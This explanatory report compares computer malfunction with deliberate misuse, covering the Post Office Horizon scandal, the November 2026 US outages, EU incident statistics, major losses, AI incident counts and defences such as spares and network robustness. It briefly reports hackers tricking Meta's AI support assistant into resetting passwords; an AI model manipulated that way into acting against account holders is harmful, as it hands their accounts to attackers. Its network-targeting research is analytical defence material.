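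A shortfall looks the same whether somebody has taken the money or the computer has the wrong total. In 2015, a Post Office branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash when the screen froze. The person at the counter pressed the enter key again, and Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, recorded the delivery four times. Its records now showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short even though no cash was missing.

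#### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 1999, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement burdensome and of little use, and Parliament repealed it just as Horizon was arriving in branches.

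The presumption has a good practical basis. Most computer records are right, and without it a prosecutor might need an engineer in court to introduce a bank statement. But the records that reach court are not a random sample. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce an account every month, and the system gets 99.9% of them right. That leaves 144 false accounts a year. If each shows a shortfall, and 100 sub-postmasters steal in the same year, the computer causes 59% of the shortfalls, leaving aside honest counting mistakes. So even when a system is very reliable, system error can be the most likely explanation for the cases that reach a prosecutor.

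The presumption also meant that sub-postmasters who suspected Horizon had to produce evidence of a fault, but they did not have access to the records they needed, which were Fujitsu's records of known errors and of changes to the accounts. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied for years that such remote changes were possible. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions on a single day in April 2021. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

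#### The inquiry's findings and the state of redress

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge leading the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. It covers the human cost and compensation, and Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) says the volume describes the ordeal as "disastrous". The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, while the BBC gives a figure of more than 900 wrongly accused. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them, and that at least 59 had contemplated it. He also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty, though they maintained it was accurate.

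Horizon's errors were malfunctions, since its task was to keep correct accounts and nobody meant it to fail. Most of the harm came from what people did with the errors. If the Post Office had treated the Dalmellington shortfall and others like it as possible computer faults, correcting them would have taken some staff time. If anyone knowingly took an unreliable figure to court, that would come close to misuse of the system by its owner. Police are investigating possible crimes at the Post Office. But according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, they are waiting to recommend charges until the rest of the inquiry's report appears, which could not happen before September 2026.

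Parliament passed a law in 2024 to clear the convicted sub-postmasters as a group. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the official count of convictions quashed under the law was 611 people or cases when a parliamentary committee reviewed the redress system that year. The committee found that 1,528 people were still waiting for a first offer of compensation. Fixed-sum offers took 143 days on average, against a target of 30. Fujitsu had accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute to the cost but had paid nothing.

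By 30 September 2026, over 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million, an average of roughly £120,000 each, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The redress schemes had settled 87% of the claims received. The scheme for people with convictions will close to new claims on 31 July 2027. In October the government promised new independent reviews for some people who had been refused a fixed sum or thought they had accepted too little. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) records Williams's recommendation that "full and fair" redress should mean what a civil court would award.

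Horizon may not have been the first such system. The government is compensating sub-postmasters over an earlier accounting program called Capture, and an independent investigator will examine other software that branches used before Horizon.

### Six days in November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026 a series of outages in the United States gave the public a chance to make either mistake. The five best known were these:

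| Date | Organisation | What stopped or slowed | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services, for almost 24 hours | A hidden defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads |
| 13 November | FAA | Departures nationwide, for over four hours | A contractor's work on the communications network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transactions, for most of the working day | A software bug |
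| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance |

Microsoft gave the fullest account, blaming a combination of software defects, redirected traffic and reduced server capacity in a preliminary report summarised in ABP Live's *Microsoft, Apple, NSA Outages Within A Week*. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) adds that the extra traffic came from Teams and that the outage reached 74 countries and territories. The NSA's failure alarmed people more than a broken e-mail service did, although an outside attacker would have had trouble reaching its network, which does not connect to the public internet.

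Officials soon ruled out an attack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said "this is not a cyberattack", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that the events were connected. Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that cybersecurity officials considered the events unrelated, but then said that an unnamed technology expert had blamed AI.

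Marcus Rogers, the Purdue cyber forensics specialist, criticized companies for first saying that they did not know the cause and then saying that it was not a cyberattack. "And if you don't know, how do you know it's not a cyberattack?" he asked in the Los Angeles Times. The FAA was open to this criticism because, four days after the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the root cause was still unclear.

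Operators can rule out one cause of a problem without knowing the real one. Pete Ashdown, who runs an internet provider in Utah, made a similar point in Fox 13 News' *Experts urge calm as outages hit NSA network*. He said operators can generally tell whether trouble comes from outside or inside their network. But he accepted that it could still be a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, which would make the trouble seem to come from inside.

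A company's denial that an attack caused an outage is more reliable if investigators have searched thoroughly for one. Suppose 5% of major outages come from attacks. If investigators find nothing in a search that would detect 90% of attacks, the chance of an attack falls to about 0.5%. If the search would detect only 20%, the chance is still about 4%. A company that issues a denial in the first hour has probably done the less thorough kind of search.

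Clayton's later statement was more careful. According to ABC News, he told House lawmakers on 18 November that, based on what officials knew and "after a great deal of diligence", these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes, not "a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". Under that wording, a lone attacker could still have caused one of the outages, though nobody has published evidence of this.

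### Whether it could be a coincidence

Several experts thought the outages came too close together to be independent. T.J. Marlin, head of a Utah technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency. Rajiv Garg of Emory University argued in Fox 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial* that the outages had to be connected, though he had seen no public sign of a link. Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, said the events looked connected but the available evidence suggested they were not.

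How likely several outages are to occur close together by coincidence depends mainly on how often notable outages normally happen. If they occur independently at an average rate of *m* a week, the chance of exactly *k* in a given week follows the Poisson distribution, *m*^k × e^(−m) / *k*!. At an average of two a week, the chance of five or fewer in a given week is about 98.34%, which leaves about 1.7% for six or more. The chance that at least one week in a year has six or more is 1 − 0.9834^52, or about 58%.

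At one outage a week, the yearly figure is only about 3%. Experts who disagree about whether the cluster is astonishing or unremarkable may therefore be assuming different outage rates.

Even these figures understate the chance of a cluster, because they are based on fixed calendar weeks. The November outages ran from a Thursday to the following Tuesday, and people would have found six outages in any seven days equally striking. If the seven days can start at any time, the chance of such a cluster in a year rises to roughly 90% when outages average two a week and 12% when they average one.

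Nobody keeps an official count of notable outages, but Sellers (2026) made an informal one for his blog in *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*. He included only significant disruptions at nationally important institutions and counted each underlying failure once, however many services it affected. He found seven in the roughly 90 days before 12 November and nine in the six days starting on that date. At the earlier rate of a little over one every two weeks, the chance that a year would include a seven-day period with six or more outages is below 1%, and the chance of one with nine is far smaller. Even if outages averaged two a week, only about 7% of years would include a seven-day period with nine.

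Coincidence is a poor explanation if his counts are right, but he compared a week when many people were looking for outages with weeks when hardly anyone was. His nine outages include trouble signing in to Marriott's website and app, which might have gone unreported in September. His total for the six days rises from eight to nine within the article, when he adds Amazon Web Services. After the ground stop, smaller failures also became news. Fox 13 News covered a brief routing problem on Utah's education network as part of the wave of outages.

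The formula also assumes that outages are independent and that their average rate never changes. Suppose the rate is one a week for most of the year, but rises to four a week during one month because many companies are rushing out software changes. There is then about a 62% chance that at least one week that month has six or more outages, even if no outage causes another and no attacker is involved. Senator Mark Warner and Clayton both gave explanations of this kind, and the pressure to fix newly discovered weaknesses makes those explanations plausible.

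Marlin and Krebs could therefore both be right. The outages may share a background cause, as Marlin suspected, without being connected in the sense that worried the public. CityNews similarly describes them as separate failures that happened to fall close together, and says they did so much damage because of concentration among cloud providers, ageing equipment and routine maintenance. A cluster of outages is some evidence against pure coincidence, but it cannot show whether the shared cause was an attacker or an unusually large number of software updates that month.

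### The evidence and who holds it

Evidence about a particular failure is much more useful than a calculation about all failures. Logs are usually the best place to start because they can record which device sent a command and when. They can also mislead, since an intruder may use a false identity, as Boden did. At Maroochy, two separate records agreed, and Boden had not expected anyone to compare them.

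Investigators can also try to reproduce the fault, as they reportedly did for the ground stop. Reproducing it shows that a particular setting is enough to cause the failure, but not who chose the setting or why. Careless installation is by far the most likely reason the unwanted broadcasting function was active, but only records of the installation could rule out a deliberate act. Yager's renumbering of station 14 was a better way to tell a malfunction from an attack, because a malfunctioning station and an impostor would have produced different results.

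The company whose work is in question often holds the best evidence. Duffy told senators that he could not get L3Harris's logs of the ground stop "because they own it", according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). The company replied that FAA officials have been reading the logs at its headquarters. Both statements can be true, because officials who read logs on a company's premises do not have a full copy to search with their own tools and check for gaps.

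The suppliers also have reasons to disagree. Before Thanksgiving, federal officials held a call with L3Harris, Cisco and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and people familiar with it told the Wall Street Journal that the companies seemed to blame each other (Hindustan Times). Duffy's department cancelled a press conference it had planned for that week. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy referred to "potential misrepresentations" by L3Harris about its testing, installation and monitoring in his request to the inspector general. The allegations are preliminary, and L3Harris has welcomed the investigation.

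Rice reports in *Analysts Call For Investigation, Audit On US Nationwide Outages* that Erin Applebaum, a lawyer who represents airline passengers, argued that an agency or company that investigates itself is likely to take shortcuts. She wanted a congressional committee or an expert third party to oversee the investigation. Silverman (2026) reports in *Mike Johnson opposes FAA shutdown probe as Democrats demand answers* that the House Speaker was less keen, expecting committees to get involved but saying "we don't really need any investigation" to see that air traffic control needs more money. He may be right about the money, but buying new equipment will not show whether someone misconfigured the old network by accident.

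Horizon is the strongest argument for Applebaum's view. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, and it depended on Fujitsu for evidence about Fujitsu's own software. The inspector general is in a better position than the Post Office was, because the office is independent of the FAA's management and Duffy's request covers the FAA as well as L3Harris, though the office is still part of the department Duffy runs.

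The other November outages will be harder for outsiders to check. Microsoft has published an explanation, but wrote it itself. The bank regulator that plans to examine Chase's outage can demand the bank's records, but American regulators normally keep such examinations confidential. Apple has given little detail, and the NSA's network is classified.

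## Which of the two does more harm

Malfunction and misuse may rank differently depending on whether we compare how often each happens, how much harm a typical incident does, or how bad the worst incidents get. Suppose a city's trams break down 100 times in a year, delaying 1,000 passengers each time, and a saboteur stops the whole network once, delaying 150,000. Breakdowns are 100 times as common, but the sabotage delays more people than all the breakdowns combined.

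Any such comparison also depends on identifying the causes correctly. While the Post Office was blaming sub-postmasters for Horizon's errors, a count based on its records would have shown a lot of theft and very little malfunction.

### Banks and other financial firms

Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to report major incidents affecting their computer systems. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) records 3,383 for that year. Firms classed 51% as system failures, 27% as external events, 18% as payment-related and 10% as cybersecurity incidents. They also had to name root causes, which included a system failure or malfunction in about half of the incidents, an external event in 32%, a process failure in 19% and a human error in 12%.

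The shares for those four root causes add up to 113%, even without the fifth option, malicious actions, because firms can choose more than one answer. If a bank's employee skips the approval procedure and installs a faulty update, the bank can tick system failure, process failure and human error. Adding the shares to get a total for malfunctions would therefore count some incidents two or three times. In the classification by type, system failures outnumber cybersecurity incidents by about five to one.

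That ratio may exaggerate the number of separate malfunctions, because every affected firm files its own report. Small banks often share computers and suppliers, so one failure can produce dozens of reports. Suppose a supplier's computers fail and stop 40 banks, while ten other banks each suffer a separate attack. The count would show 40 malfunctions and ten attacks, although there was only one malfunction. On 27 February 2025, a faulty storage component stopped T2, which settles large euro payments between banks, for about ten hours. That single fault delayed some salaries and pensions and helped to produce a visible peak in the year's reports.

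The figures do not show whether a typical attack does more harm than a typical malfunction, because the authorities report the effects of all incidents together. Almost 60% of incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and only 30 incidents affected more than a million transactions. Firms reported no cost for almost 40% of incidents and left the question blank for another 15%. Some firms entered a date in the field for money recovered, and the authorities suspect that some misunderstood the question about cost, which should include staff time spent on the incident.

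About a third of the cybersecurity incidents were floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a website, and 31% involved stealing or altering data. A flood does little harm once it stops, but criminals can use stolen identities for years. The survey would also miss abuse by a firm itself, such as a bank deliberately programming its computers to overcharge customers, because the law defines an incident as something "unplanned by the financial entity".

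The European data therefore support only the conclusion that financial firms report many more malfunctions than attacks. Many firms still suffer attacks. In a survey the authorities cite, 28% of the banks that replied had suffered at least one successful attack that caused a major incident, down from 35% in the previous survey.

### Telephone and internet networks

Telecoms data are more useful because they measure harm as well as frequency. Card payments, air traffic control and online shops also depend on telecoms networks. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) analysed 188 major incidents for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It measured harm in user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage. If 500,000 people lose mobile service for four hours, the loss is two million user hours.

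| Cause | Incidents in 2024 | Million user hours lost | Million per incident | Million per incident in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 (60%) | 548 | 4.8 | 35.8 |
| Human errors | 35 (19%) | 402 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 (13%) | 605 | 24.2 | 6.0 |
| Malicious actions | 15 (8%) | 184 | 12.3 | 13.4 |

Over 2023 and 2024 together, users lost an average of about 19 million hours per system failure and 13 million per malicious incident, but the ranking reversed between the two years. In 2023, users lost 3,439 million hours to 96 system failures, nearly three times as much per incident as to the 16 malicious ones. In 2024, the average malicious incident did about two and a half times as much harm as the average system failure.

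The category of system failures is also narrower than malfunction. These figures count a technician's wrong setting as a human error, although the network that fails because of it has malfunctioned. In 2024, 13 human errors involving faulty software changes caused the loss of 341 million user hours, or about 26 million each, more than twice the average for malicious incidents. If all human errors count as malfunctions, the 2024 average for malfunctions rises to 6.4 million user hours lost per incident. Leaving out the 14 human errors that involved cut cables, which averaged only about 1.2 million, raises it to about 7.0 million.

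Hacking contributed almost nothing to the user hours lost to malicious acts in 2024. Three cases of arson caused the loss of 93 million user hours, seven deliberate cable cuts 61 million and three cable thefts 30 million, which together make up the whole 184 million. Without the arson, the remaining 12 incidents averaged 7.6 million, so the three fires account for much of the apparent difference between attacks and system failures.

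Hackers may have been more active than the official reports show. *2024 Telecommunications Cyber Threat Overview* (Boutemeur, 2025) used public sources to identify 30 cybersecurity incidents at telecoms companies in 2024, twice the number of malicious incidents in the official reports. One of the groups involved was Salt Typhoon, which spies on communications and is linked by American officials to the Chinese government. Spies want the network to keep working, so they may succeed without any loss of user hours. The official reports mostly cover outages, which made up 178 of their 188 incidents.

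For outages, the total number of user hours lost gives a clearer answer than the number lost per incident. System failures and human errors together caused about five times as many lost user hours as malicious actions in 2024, and about 17 times as many in 2023. These figures do not measure the harm the spying did.

### Attacks overtake malfunctions in 2025

A wider set of European figures seems to reverse the usual ranking. ENISA's published incident database covers many sectors, including energy, health, transport and banking. It recorded 753 system failures and 466 malicious actions in 2024, and 447 system failures and 941 malicious actions in 2025.

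In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency team doubted that attackers had suddenly become so much more active. He thought the change probably had something to do with new EU reporting rules, which countries have been adopting at different times. Austrian organisations that report voluntarily describe far more malicious activity than those that have to report. A country that encourages voluntary reports about minor attacks can outweigh several larger countries that do not. Lendl concluded that the figures were not fit for making decisions.

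The figures on harm support his doubts. In 2025 the average malicious action in the database led to about 23,000 lost user hours, and the average system failure to about 419,000. In 2024 malicious actions did more harm on average, with 1.7 million lost user hours against 0.8 million for system failures. An influx of reports about minor attacks would raise the number of malicious actions and lower their average harm, though the average for system failures fell too.

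Over the whole period since 2012, the averages are almost equal, at about 6.3 million user hours for system failures and 6.0 million for malicious actions. That result depends heavily on 2022, which accounts for more than 60% of the malicious total. The database also contains some obvious mistakes. For example, its 106 system failures in 2019 have a combined length of 12 million hours, or nearly 13 years each.

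### The largest losses

The average of a small sample can mislead when a few rare disasters cause most of the damage. Suppose 199 attacks out of 200 cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion. The true average is about $6 million, but a sample of 15 attacks has a 93% chance of missing the expensive one, in which case its average would be $1 million. The largest known losses therefore need separate attention.

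NotPetya is often described as the most expensive cyberattack in history. In June 2017, attackers tampered with the updates for a Ukrainian accounting program, adding software that permanently scrambled the data on computers. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as Russian military intelligence. The software spread from Ukrainian offices to multinational companies that did business in Ukraine. Maersk, the shipping company, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover hit a single company, but it stopped the carmaker's production for about five weeks and left many of its suppliers without work.

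The most harmful malfunctions include those behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, software relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The table lists these crashes with other events from earlier in the report.

| Event | Kind | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's emissions software | Misuse by the owner | More than €30 billion | Volkswagen's fines, repairs, buy-backs and legal costs |
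| Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Malfunction | More than $18 billion | Boeing's forecast of its own costs in January 2020 |
| NotPetya | Misuse by outsiders | More than $10 billion | Damage worldwide |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update | Malfunction | $5.4 billion | The 500 largest American companies, except Microsoft |
| Jaguar Land Rover attack | Misuse by outsiders | £1.9 billion | The carmaker, its suppliers and other British businesses |
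| Horizon | Malfunction, mistaken for theft | £1.7 billion | Redress paid by September 2026 |

Misuse and malfunction alternate throughout this list, so one more event or a different way of counting could change which seems worse. The estimates also measure different things. Volkswagen's and Boeing's figures are fairly reliable records or forecasts of what the companies had to pay, but they are poor measures of how much polluted air people breathed or of the loss of 346 lives.

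The NotPetya figure comes from the White House, and a former homeland security adviser later confirmed it to the magazine Wired. The government did not publish a detailed calculation. Merck, FedEx and Maersk, three of the worst-hit companies, lost roughly $2 billion between them, so most of the total is much harder to check. The CrowdStrike estimate is also rough, and a worldwide figure would be higher and might be close to NotPetya's.

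For Jaguar Land Rover, the estimate comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organisation that rates the severity of cyberattacks. It estimated losses of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, spread across more than 5,000 organisations. The carmaker reported £196 million in direct costs for the quarter in which the attack began. Most of the difference comes from cars it did not build and parts its suppliers could not sell. The centre had to estimate these losses from a model of how quickly production would recover.

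In finance, theft has caused larger sudden losses than malfunction. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, an attack the FBI blamed on North Korea. That was roughly three times what Knight Capital lost when its own software malfunctioned in 2012.

An attacker could probably do more damage than any of these events did. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, technicians could repair most computers by deleting one file. An attacker who controlled the same update channel could have destroyed the data and tried to destroy the backups too. NotPetya did its damage through a tax program that few people outside Ukraine had heard of. However, an attacker has to get in without being caught, and a government may hold back for fear of retaliation, whereas a faulty update can happen without skill or motive. The worst attack would probably do more harm than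 the worst accident of the same reach, but this conclusion rests on what attackers could do, and past events don't yet show whether it is right.

### Incidents that involve AI

In counts of AI incidents, misuse makes up a much larger share than malfunction, but the share depends on which incidents a study includes. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, to find out whether companies had warned investors about each kind of harm. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could compare a company's SEC filings from before and after the event.

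An AI model assigned each incident one main type of risk out of 24, and it agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100. The first rule for doubtful cases is to classify them by who or what drove the harm. An incident belongs under "malicious actors and misuse" if a person deliberately used AI to hurt someone, and under misinformation or failures of AI systems if the system went wrong by itself. For example, a fraudster's fake video counts as misuse, but a fact that a chatbot invented does not.

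Misuse made up 43% of all 9,001 incidents, but only 8% of the 1,901 in which a company registered with the SEC had supplied or used the AI system. The share for AI failures and limitations rose from 13% to 30%. The shares differ mainly because the smaller group leaves out incidents that can't be linked to such a company, and in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases nobody had named any organisation behind the system. A woman who loses her savings to a cloned voice rarely learns which program cloned it, whereas the make of a crashed car is obvious. The 8% is therefore not a reliable measure of how common misuse is.

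Even the 43% does not match a definition based on intention, and two classification rules make misuse look rarer than it is. First, attacks on an AI system itself come under privacy and security, and for some results Allmendinger and colleagues group them with "system failures". In April 2026, for example, hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords. That was misuse by outsiders, but it adds to the total for system failures. Second, a company's deliberate abuse of its own AI may appear under another heading, such as privacy or working conditions.

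News coverage may have the opposite effect, since most of the incidents come from a database built on news reports. A faked video of a politician makes a good story, while reporters may never hear of a program that wrongly refuses a few hundred loans.

The count also isn't weighted by severity. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. In 2023 Snapchat's chatbot posted a meaningless two-coloured picture because of a glitch. Each counts as one incident, with the same type of failure. The study supports the view that deliberate misuse is a large part of the reported harm from AI, but not that it does more damage than failures.

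### From past counts to future danger

Past incidents are a limited guide to future ones because both the causes and the reporting have changed. Naydenov and colleagues note that most countries have lowered their thresholds for reporting telecoms incidents in recent years, so the number of reports can rise even if networks become no less reliable. In finance, the great majority of incidents qualified as major because of how long a service was down or how many clients and transactions they affected. These criteria are better at catching malfunctions, which usually interrupt something, than data thefts that interrupt nothing.

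Some attacks are never counted because they go unnoticed, either for months or permanently. Some malfunctions also stay hidden, as Horizon's did for years.

A low count may also show that defences are working. The European Supervisory Authorities interpret the small share of cybersecurity incidents in finance this way. In *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger found 11 cyber operations of the highest intensity in Europe, down from 18 the year before, but they did not think attackers had become less ambitious. Defenders had stopped a severe attack on Poland's power grid before it could do enough damage to affect the statistics, which is not a reason to protect the grid less.

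Suppose a bank has 50 malfunctions a year and faces 10,000 attempted break-ins, of which one in 1,000 succeeds. Malfunctions are then five times as common as successful attacks. If the number of attempts rises to 50,000 and the defences stay the same, 50 attacks succeed, as many as there are malfunctions. If attackers also get better tools and one attempt in 200 succeeds, the bank suffers 250 successful attacks. Testing and spare equipment limit malfunctions much as defences limit break-ins, but only attackers deliberately look for ways around the safeguards.

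Attackers change their methods. European telecoms companies reported no malicious cable cuts in 2023, but in 2024 such cuts caused their customers to lose 61 million user hours. A company that had prepared only for the previous year's attacks would not have been prepared for cable cuts.

None of these figures cover the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cybersecurity centre has reported since September 2026. The financial data end in December 2025 and the main telecoms data a year earlier. Malfunctions may also be increasing, because companies are rushing to install security fixes, some of which will be faulty. The ratio of five system failures to each attack in finance may therefore not hold for 2026, and nobody yet knows how much it has changed.

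### Traffic and shops

Comparable figures for traffic are much harder to find. ENISA's database contains 161 incidents reported by transport companies for 2025. The agency's separate study of attacks, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, covers 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. Transport was the second most frequent target, with 7.5% of them, or about 366. The two counts are not directly comparable, because ENISA collected them in different ways and over different periods, and many attacks on a railway's or an airport's website delay nobody. A proper comparison would need the cause of each disruption and the passenger hours lost.

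Individual cases suggest that malfunctions have disrupted more air travel than attacks have. The American ground stop of November 2026 and the cancellations that followed affected more than 1.5 million passengers, and the British flight-plan failure affected over 700,000. The best-known recent attack caused serious but smaller disruption. In September 2025, criminals disabled check-in software that Collins Aerospace supplies to several European airports. Staff at some airports had to check passengers in by hand, and Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. The hijackings of 11 September 2001 caused far more harm than any of these, but the hijackers overpowered the crews and did not need to manipulate an automated system.

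Fatal cases are too rare for a reliable comparison of deaths from malfunction and misuse. The two Boeing crashes killed 346 people. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100. The autopilot followed that setting, and all 150 people on board died in the French Alps. This was misuse by an insider, and one more case like it would bring the two totals close together. Waymo's figures compare its cars with human drivers, not crashes caused by faults with crashes caused by sabotage.

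It is no easier to judge which does more harm to shops. ENISA's list of sectors includes food distribution and postal services but not retail in general. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the 2025 attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op cost between £270 million and £440 million. CyberCube estimated that the malfunction at Amazon Web Services six months later caused insured losses of between $38 million and $581 million. The first estimate covers two retailers and the businesses around them, while the second covers only what insurers might have to pay for thousands of companies. Even these two well-studied events therefore do not show whether misuse or malfunction costs commerce more.

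## Whether the same defences work against both

Some defences work against both malfunction and misuse, and a company that cannot tell which will cost it more would prefer to buy those. Others help against only one, and a few of these make the other worse.

### Spares

The usual protection against breakdown is a spare, which helps most when the two units fail independently. If two computers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, the chance that both fail that day is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

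Some causes, such as a flood or a mistake in shared software, stop both computers at once. If each computer has a 0.001 chance of failing and 10% of failures have a shared cause, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.001 from shared causes plus (0.9 × 0.001)² from separate ones, or about one in 10,000. That is about a hundred times the risk if failures were independent. A third identical computer would hardly reduce it, because the flood or the mistake would stop that one too.

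For software, the shared part can be much larger than 10%. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems for nuclear plants, estimated it at 12.3% for hardware and 56.8% for software whose copies differed little. At 56.8%, the pair would fail together about once in 1,760 days, while a single unit would fail once in 1,000. These percentages come from a scoring table that the researchers adapted for software, so they are estimates rather than counts of real failures.

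If poor maintenance ruined one generator at a nuclear plant, it could have ruined the spare too, even if the spare starts when tested. Plant owners often conclude from such a test after a breakdown that the spare was never in danger. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, does not accept this, as its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* explains.

An attacker is an extreme case of a shared cause of failure. Someone who has found a way to disable one unit can usually disable an identical spare a moment later, so the spare adds almost no protection. Even without an attacker, the backup for Britain's flight-plan converter failed in the same way as the main unit. Maersk, the shipping company, had about 150 copies of the records that controlled who could log in to its network, and the copies kept each other up to date. According to Wired, the NotPetya attack of 2017 wiped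 every copy except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected.

A spare that runs different software gives better protection. In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed having separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification and using the majority's answer. If three versions each give a wrong answer once in 1,000 runs, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same run about three times in a million. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of an anti-missile program through a million tests in 1986, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) attributes such shared mistakes to gaps in the specification, which programmers with similar training tend to fill in the same wrong way.

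Using two different programs also forces an attacker to find two flaws instead of one, but this does not help if a single stolen password gives access to both. A second copy of the data can make theft easier, because thieves need to break into only one of the two places that hold it.

### Random losses and chosen targets

An airline that connects 100 towns through one hub copes well with accidents. A storm that closes one of the 101 airports at random will cut off only one town 99% of the time, but a saboteur would choose the hub and cut off all 100.

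In 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* that this pattern could apply to a whole class of networks. They compared two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes (points) and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had about the same number of links. The other was "scale-free", meaning that most nodes had very few links and a handful had a great many. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with *k* links is roughly proportional to *k*^(−γ). For a map of the Internet, γ was about 2.5, so nodes with ten links were between five and six times as common as nodes with 20.

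They then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random did not change this average, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. The network broke into disconnected pieces once they had removed about 18% of its nodes, starting with the best connected. The more even network broke up at about 28%, and it made little difference whether they removed its nodes at random or started with the best connected.

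The study's map of the Internet had 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of them at random, or about 155, had no effect on the average distance between nodes, but removing the 155 best-connected nodes more than tripled it. When the best-connected nodes were removed first, the map broke into fragments after about 3% of all nodes were gone.

#### How far real infrastructure fits

Later researchers disagreed about how common such networks are. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 data sets and found the strongest level of evidence for a scale-free pattern in only 4%. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues in response that many more networks qualify once researchers allow for their limited size.

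The location of the well-connected nodes matters more to anyone defending a network. A router can handle only so much traffic, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. Li, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, report that the core of the Internet is a mesh of routers with few but very fast connections. A router with many slow connections is more likely to be near the edge, where its loss cuts off local customers but leaves the rest of the network working.

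Willinger, Alderson and Doyle, in *Mathematics and the Internet*, traced many of the supposed hubs in the core to faulty measurement. The tool researchers used to map routers could not map the inside of some companies' networks, so it recorded each of those networks as one machine with a huge number of connections. The map that Albert and colleagues used has a different problem, because each node is an organisation's entire network, and an attacker would have to shut down that whole network to remove the node.

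Power grids are not scale-free in the same way, but they are also more vulnerable to targeted attacks than to random failures. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern American grid and a standard test network. Their model tracked the flow of electricity, so an overloaded line could shut down and overload the next. Losing ten nodes blacked out 20% of demand on average when the nodes were chosen at random, 72% when they were the ones carrying the most power, and 5% when they were the ones carrying the least.

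Hines and colleagues also found that a map of connections alone is a poor guide to a particular blackout. Some failures that barely affected the connections caused very large blackouts, and each measure of damage gave a different set of most dangerous nodes. An attacker faces the same uncertainty. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* that finding the best targets in a network of just 50 nodes by testing every combination would take about a million billion tests. But an attacker does not need the best combination, because choosing the busiest nodes in the grid simulation did more than three times as much damage as choosing nodes at random.

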